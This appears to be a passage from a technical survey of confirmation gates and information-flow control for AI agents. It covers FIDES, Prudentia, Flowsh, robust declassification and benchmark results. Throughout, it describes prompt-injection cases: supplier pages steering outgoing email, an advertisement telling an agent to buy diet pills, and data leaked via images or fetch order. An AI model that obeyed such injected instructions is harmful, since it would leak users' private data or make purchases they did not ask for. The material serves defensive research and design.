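Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending something to an outsider as irreversible. When an edit triggers only an incidental notification, they classify the action by whether the edit itself can be reversed. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, agreeing with only 75 and rating 67 more cautiously. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change.

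For a confirmation gate, the stricter reading seems right. The harness can turn off the notification where the service allows it. Otherwise, it should treat the edit as an outgoing message and show the recipients on the card. This will cause some needless questions, though fewer if the harness can identify which ticket changes trigger an email.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on where it happens. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. *Magentic-UI* always asks the user before an upload, but it marks clicking a button as "maybe" irreversible and asks a model to decide each time. That is reasonable, since a button might open a menu or place an order, but it brings back the weaknesses of an automated check.

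### When nobody answers

A gate that holds an action safely can still leave the task stuck for days. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer. If there is still no answer, the system should use a safe fallback, normally blocking the action. The second reviewer needs the authority to approve the action and enough context to judge it, because otherwise escalation only sends the request to someone more willing to approve it.

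What happens to the unfinished work is a separate choice. *Cordon* rolls back staged changes when a request times out. This is tidy, but it could discard hours of useful work because the user was asleep. For private drafts, it would often be better to keep the staged copy and cancel the pending message. When the user returns, the agent can check whether the facts have changed and then prepare a new approval request.

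Blocking an action can also cause harm. Suppose an agent shuts down a service for maintenance and then needs approval to restart it. If nobody answers and the harness blocks the restart by default, the service stays down. The harness should ask for approval of both steps before the shutdown, when a refusal would leave the service running.

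## Can tracking the data tell a system when to ask a person?

The same action can be safe at one point in a task and dangerous at another. Fetching the supplier's page reveals nothing private if the agent hasn't opened the price list yet. A rule such as "ask before every fetch" doesn't account for this, so the system asks for approval even when no private data is at risk.

Information-flow control decides whether to ask a person based on where the data came from. The harness labels everything the agent reads, works out labels for whatever the agent produces from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. It asks a person only when the check fails.

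### How labels combine

The method dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents with a system called FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data.

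When the agent makes something new, z, from two pieces of data, x and y, the stricter label wins:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If a stranger wrote either document, the summary is untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the harness normally gives each answer the combined label of the whole prompt. This is cautious, because an email that uses nothing from the price list still gets the price list's label. As the agent reads more, the prompt's combined label can only get stricter.

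### Two rules and the price-list task

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls:

- **Trusted action:** the harness runs a consequential call only if no untrusted content influenced the decision to make it or its arguments.
- **Permitted flow:** the harness sends data only if every recipient may read it.

Permitted flow doesn't stop an injection from making the agent act, but it limits who can receive the data. Trusted action lets the agent send confidential data to anyone if no outsider could have influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user meant to send it. A designer can require a call to pass both rules or accept one that passes either.

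For the price-list task, suppose the user's request is trusted and public, the price list is trusted but only the company may read it, and the supplier's page is untrusted and public. The table shows the labels on the prompt just before each step.

| Step | Integrity | Who may read it | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the price list | Trusted | Anyone | Not needed | Not needed |
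| 2. Fetch the supplier's page | Trusted | The company | Passes | Fails |
| 3. Fetch the second address | Untrusted | The company | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Show the draft with its image | Untrusted | The company | Fails | Fails |
| 5. Send the email | Untrusted | The company | Fails | Fails |

If an action has to satisfy only one of the rules, the harness first asks for approval at step 3. If it has to satisfy both, the harness also asks at step 2, even though the user typed that address. The label check can't establish that the address is harmless, because the model wrote the request after reading the private prices. The harness could allow the request by adding one of the rules for web addresses.

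Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so a harness that copied their set-up wouldn't check the draft at step 4, and the image would load without the user being asked. The designer has to either block remote images or treat displaying them as sending data. With images blocked, the user answers two questions, at steps 3 and 5.

Browsing first removes one of the approvals. The second fetch still fails the trusted-action rule, but it passes the permitted-flow rule because the prompt contains no private data yet, so only the email needs approval. The harness determines this from the labels, without requiring a person to recognize that the new order is safer.

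### Hiding text from the agent

FIDES avoids many approval requests by keeping untrusted text out of the main prompt. It stores the text in a variable, and the agent sees only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model with no tools answer a question about it. FIDES stores that answer in a variable too.

Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The main agent fetches the emails, has the separate model summarise them and sends the result. The decision to send the message remains trusted because the main agent never sees text that a stranger wrote.

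This is harder when the next step depends on the content, such as when the agent should create a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. A policy may then let the agent act on that answer, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. The email's author can still determine the answer, so this method suits a calendar event better than a payment.

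Hiding text can also remove a question the user needed. Costa and colleagues' example rule for messages requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allows untrusted content in the text. The price-list email would pass this rule, because the user asked for the reply and named the supplier. But the separate model that compared the prices has read both the list and the supplier's page, so hidden instructions could have made it quote the maximum price. Applying permitted flow to the text would restore the question.

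The team tested FIDES on the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. This last result calls for some caution because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, while a real company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

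The checks also stopped legitimate work. The ordinary agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on Slack tasks. With the same checks, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. It completed 41% of travel tasks, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES reached 68%.

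In these tests, a failed check blocked the call. A confirmation gate could instead ask a person whether to allow it, which would change what the person's answer means.

### Approval as declassification

A user who approves the email at step 5 releases text that the labels would otherwise block, which is called declassification. The user also accepts an action that the supplier's page may have influenced. Researchers call this endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted.

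Declassification is a weak point in any system that tracks labels, because an attacker who can trigger it doesn't have to get past the labels. To make it safer, *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the condition that attackers should not be able to affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain the condition with a very short program:

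if x is true, copy the secret z into the public variable y

An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can put a different secret into z controls which secret is released. If the attacker can change neither, the declassification is robust, and someone who interferes with the program learns no more than someone who only watches it.

At a confirmation gate, the user's answer corresponds to x and the payload to z. The supplier's page can influence the payload because the agent read the page before writing the email. It can also influence the answer if the approval card includes the agent's summary, because the user then decides based on a description that the supplier helped to write.

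This is a second reason to leave the agent's description off the card, and a reason to hide tool results from an automated check, as auto mode does.

A trusted card protects the answer better than it protects the payload. The user sees the real email, but an outsider may have influenced its wording and figures. Myers and colleagues found strict robustness too restrictive for many useful systems, so they defined a weaker version that lets a program explicitly endorse some untrusted data. Approval at step 5 can meet only the weaker version.

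The user can do better by deciding, before the agent fetches the page, what data it may send out. The supplier then can't influence an instruction such as "you may quote quantities but no prices". The harness still has to enforce the instruction, which is easiest if the email has separate fields for quantities and prices.

Robustness doesn't limit how much data leaves. A user can decide, without anyone's influence, to send the whole price list to the wrong company. Limiting the amount per email isn't enough either. If the agent may quote one price per email and the supplier's text determines which one, the supplier can collect the whole list over enough emails.

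### A release for one email

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that makes each declassification as narrow as possible. When the agent wants to send sensitive data to a recipient that isn't cleared for it, the runtime can ask a person for a one-shot release. The release covers:

- the agent process and the operation
- the recipient, and the current version of the list that says which recipients are trusted
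- the payload, identified by its digest
- the versions of the files and other objects the data came from
- the labels on that data
- the limits set for the task
- a deadline

The digest and the single use work much as they do in Agent Step-Up. The release is also tied to its sources, so if a colleague updates the price list after the user approves the email, the release no longer matches, even if the email's text is the same. This is useful when the new list shows that the quoted price is wrong, but it will sometimes stop an email over a change that doesn't matter.

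The release doesn't change the labels. After the email goes out, the price list is as confidential as before, and the next email needs its own release. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate permission, which the agent's built-in memory tools can't request.

User approval has two limits. The runtime offers a release only for recipients the list allows to receive data that sensitive, so an injected instruction can't trigger a request to send secrets to an unlisted server. A release also can't waive a tool's minimum integrity level. If the email tool required trusted input, the user could approve sending the prices, but the tool would still reject the draft because the supplier influenced it. The price-list task would fail unless whoever set up the tool had chosen a lower minimum. Requiring trusted input is probably right for payments but too strict for ordinary correspondence.

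If the system crashes and can't determine whether the email went out, it treats the release as used and doesn't resend. In Zhang's main evaluation, the runtime completed all 33 tasks with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. A system this strict could still ask for approval constantly, depending on how many releases a typical task needs.

### Counting the questions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier studies judged labels unfairly. Those studies counted a task as failed if the labels blocked any call, then compared the result with an unprotected agent's. Careful products ask a person before consequential actions, so the fair comparison is with an agent that asks before every such action.

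Their paper therefore proposes two measures. For each task, the researchers count the calls that break the policy and assume that a person approves them. If there are n tasks:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k such calls) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes without asking anyone, and TCR@∞ is the share it finishes with unlimited approvals. The other measure is the total number of approvals across completed tasks. It excludes failed tasks, where the agent often repeated the same forbidden call and a real user would have given up.

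Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and tries to finish the task with as few questions as possible:

1. Each tool's description states the policy that applies to it, and the agent keeps track of its own integrity label. It can therefore predict which calls will need approval.
2. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the agent has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
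3. It then either asks the user to endorse the text, which keeps the prompt trusted, or opens the text without asking, which makes the prompt untrusted from then on.

The best choice at step 3 depends on the rest of the task. If an email lists ten jobs, endorsing the email takes one question, while opening it without endorsement takes ten, one for each job. If the agent only needs to show the user something from the email, it can open the email without asking. The agent did this in one recorded run to retrieve a password-reset link. The policy treats showing a link as harmless, although the user may well click it.

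The model chooses which text to open, but ordinary software determines whether a call needs approval, so a hijacked agent can waste the user's time but can't skip the approval step.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Total approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
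| The same agent with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed. The agent that always asked needed about three approvals for every four. Even that agent finished 63% of tasks with at most one question, so these tasks need far fewer approvals than a long coding session.

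The planning method seems to need a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without asking and used 23.8 approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3% and used 7.8. Prudentia also costs more to run. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, it cost 3.9 cents, compared with 0.4 cents for the simple agent with labels.

On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing agents, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking the user to approve anything. The ordinary agent followed injected instructions in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. However, WASP is an easy test for a system that hides untrusted text, because the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent never had to read what strangers had written to do that.

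Endorsement spares the user the most questions, but it is also the riskiest part of the design. A user who endorses an email vouches for every instruction in it, including any they overlooked. In the price-list task, endorsing the supplier's page would keep the prompt trusted, so the second fetch and the email would both pass the trusted-action rule, and the private prices would leave without another question. The team declined to offer advance declassification because whether private data should leave depends on the situation, yet endorsing a page can have much the same effect. For this task, it is better to leave the page unendorsed and approve the email itself.

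### Labels that spread

Labels can spread until almost every action needs approval, which researchers call label creep. In the price-list task, this happens after two steps, and every later outgoing action fails both rules. If the user then asks for an email about lunch in the same conversation, it will need approval because the agent has already read a price list and a web page.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing work among several agents could prevent this. They simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, each a set of linked tool calls, without running a language model. Some calls introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received labelled data kept the label permanently, and no one could declassify anything. The team measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or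 ran under one.

Using more agents, giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them and letting agents communicate directly all slowed the spread of labels. When a central coordinator relayed the messages, it picked up the labels and passed them on. In one test with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher with a coordinator than in an ideal arrangement with only the links the task needed.

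The drawback of direct links is that someone has to monitor them. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to declassify data. They count every call under a sensitive label as a loss, though a real policy would allow many of these calls, so the simulation is better evidence about which designs help than about how many questions a user would face.

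### Following a command as it runs

Labels spread faster when the harness can't determine what data an action touched. Shell commands are the worst case, because a one-line command can start programs that read hundreds of files and contact several servers. To be safe, the harness must treat the command as having read both secret and untrusted data.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, replace the guess with observation. Their shell, Flowsh, handles a command like this:

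1. It runs the command in a sandbox, starting with the agent's current labels.
2. It adds the labels of every file the command opens and every server it contacts.
3. Before a network request leaves, it checks whether the destination may receive data with those labels. If not, it leaves the request unsent, and the agent can ask the user to approve another attempt.
4. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes. If a change breaks the policy, the user accepts or rejects all the changes together.
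5. It stores labels with the files, so that a later session knows where their contents came from.

The team compared Flowsh with three fixed sandboxes and with a simple label system that treats all shell output as secret and untrusted. GPT-6.2 Sol did 17 office-type tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, three times each. A simulated approver refused everything an attack had influenced and approved the rest.

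| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than the lax sandbox, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. These ratios probably overstate the reduction in everyday use. The researchers added an approval prompt for every call that a sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe, and a lax sandbox can guarantee very little. Someone who already relies on an automated check sees far fewer prompts than this sandbox baseline.

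The comparison with simple labels is fairer, since both systems track data. They completed the same share of tasks on Terminal-Bench, but Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per task, compared with 9.4 for simple labels. Most of that reduction must come from identifying what each command read.

As expected from the lethal trifecta, office tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data needed an average of 2.48 approvals each, while tasks with only one or neither needed none. When the researchers removed the approver and blocked every violation, the agent completed only 6 of 27 runs of the tasks that combined both. For that kind of work, labels reduce the number of approvals needed but can't replace the approver.

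In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first question the approver saw was about the attack itself. That may help with habituation. Flowsh can also show the approver which confidential data might leave and which protected files would change. Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether this information improves people's decisions.

### Telling the agent why

Some refused calls don't need a person, because the agent could reach the same goal in a permitted way. In *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), the harness sends the agent the reason for each refusal and lets it try again.

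Rules that track individual records are more precise than one trust label for a whole prompt. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again. During checkout, the agent has to open its email for a verification code and finds an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills too. Both product numbers are valid, but only the shirt's comes from the user's order history. A rule that requires product numbers to come from the order history blocks the pills and returns a message with instructions to buy the shirt from that history.

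The team varied only what happened after a violation, using the model Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a harder relative of AgentDojo.

| After a violation | Change in task success, compared with no defence |
| --- | --- |
| End the task | −36.2% |
| Say only that the call broke a security policy | −10.5% |
| Explain which rule failed and which data to use | +6.5% |

Attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time in all three versions, so the explanation affected usefulness rather than safety. The gain over no defence makes sense because an undefended agent that follows an advertisement may never return to the user's task.

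This system explains a rule after the agent breaks it, which would work well with Prudentia's approach of giving the agent the rules before it plans. In the price-list task, the harness could refuse the second address and tell the agent to use an address from the user or a search. The agent might then finish without asking the user about step 3.

But someone has to write the rules, which differ from task to task. Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 generate most of them from a few hand-checked examples. Rules that were too strict lowered task success on AgentDojo for one model, Kimi K2.5. Some rules rely on a language model, for instance to decide whether a file contains a secret key, and those can fail like any other automated check. With such a rule, a detailed refusal might help a hijacked agent find a version of the blocked action that passes.

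### What labels can't settle

A label check can miss attacks when its labels are too broad or too trusting. Flowsh gives all data from one server the same label, so on a site such as GitHub its labels don't distinguish the user's own project from a stranger's comment. In the Terminal-Bench tests, it labelled package repositories as trusted. This avoids many questions during software installation, but outsiders can publish packages on many such sites. Flowsh would then trust every step of the attack that Willison worried about, in which one package's instructions lead the agent to install another. Labelling the repositories as untrusted would catch more attacks, but the user would have to answer more questions.

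Data can also leave through channels that the labels don't cover. FIDES controls the data that the agent puts into a call, but someone who can see which calls it makes, and in what order, may still learn something. Costa and colleagues accept this, because preventing it would rule out nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything private. An agent can leak data this way through its choice of ordinary web pages, so limiting the number of fetches is still useful. Labels also don't control timing, or what an authorised recipient does with the data afterwards.

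Labels also cannot show whether the user wants an action that the policy permits. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description, which FIDES had hidden. The password change passed the check because the agent had used only trusted data. The agent that tried to cancel the wrong cluster job would probably have passed too, because no outsider was involved.

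Kolluri and colleagues make the same distinction. A passed check can replace a person's approval as a defence against injection, but it doesn't protect against a model that misunderstands the request. This problem is worse for confidential data if passing either rule is enough, because an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send the price list to the wrong contact without asking for approval. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring permitted flow even when the prompt is trusted, which would catch that email but require more approvals. It wouldn't catch a wrong deletion or a duplicate order, so those still need their own gate.
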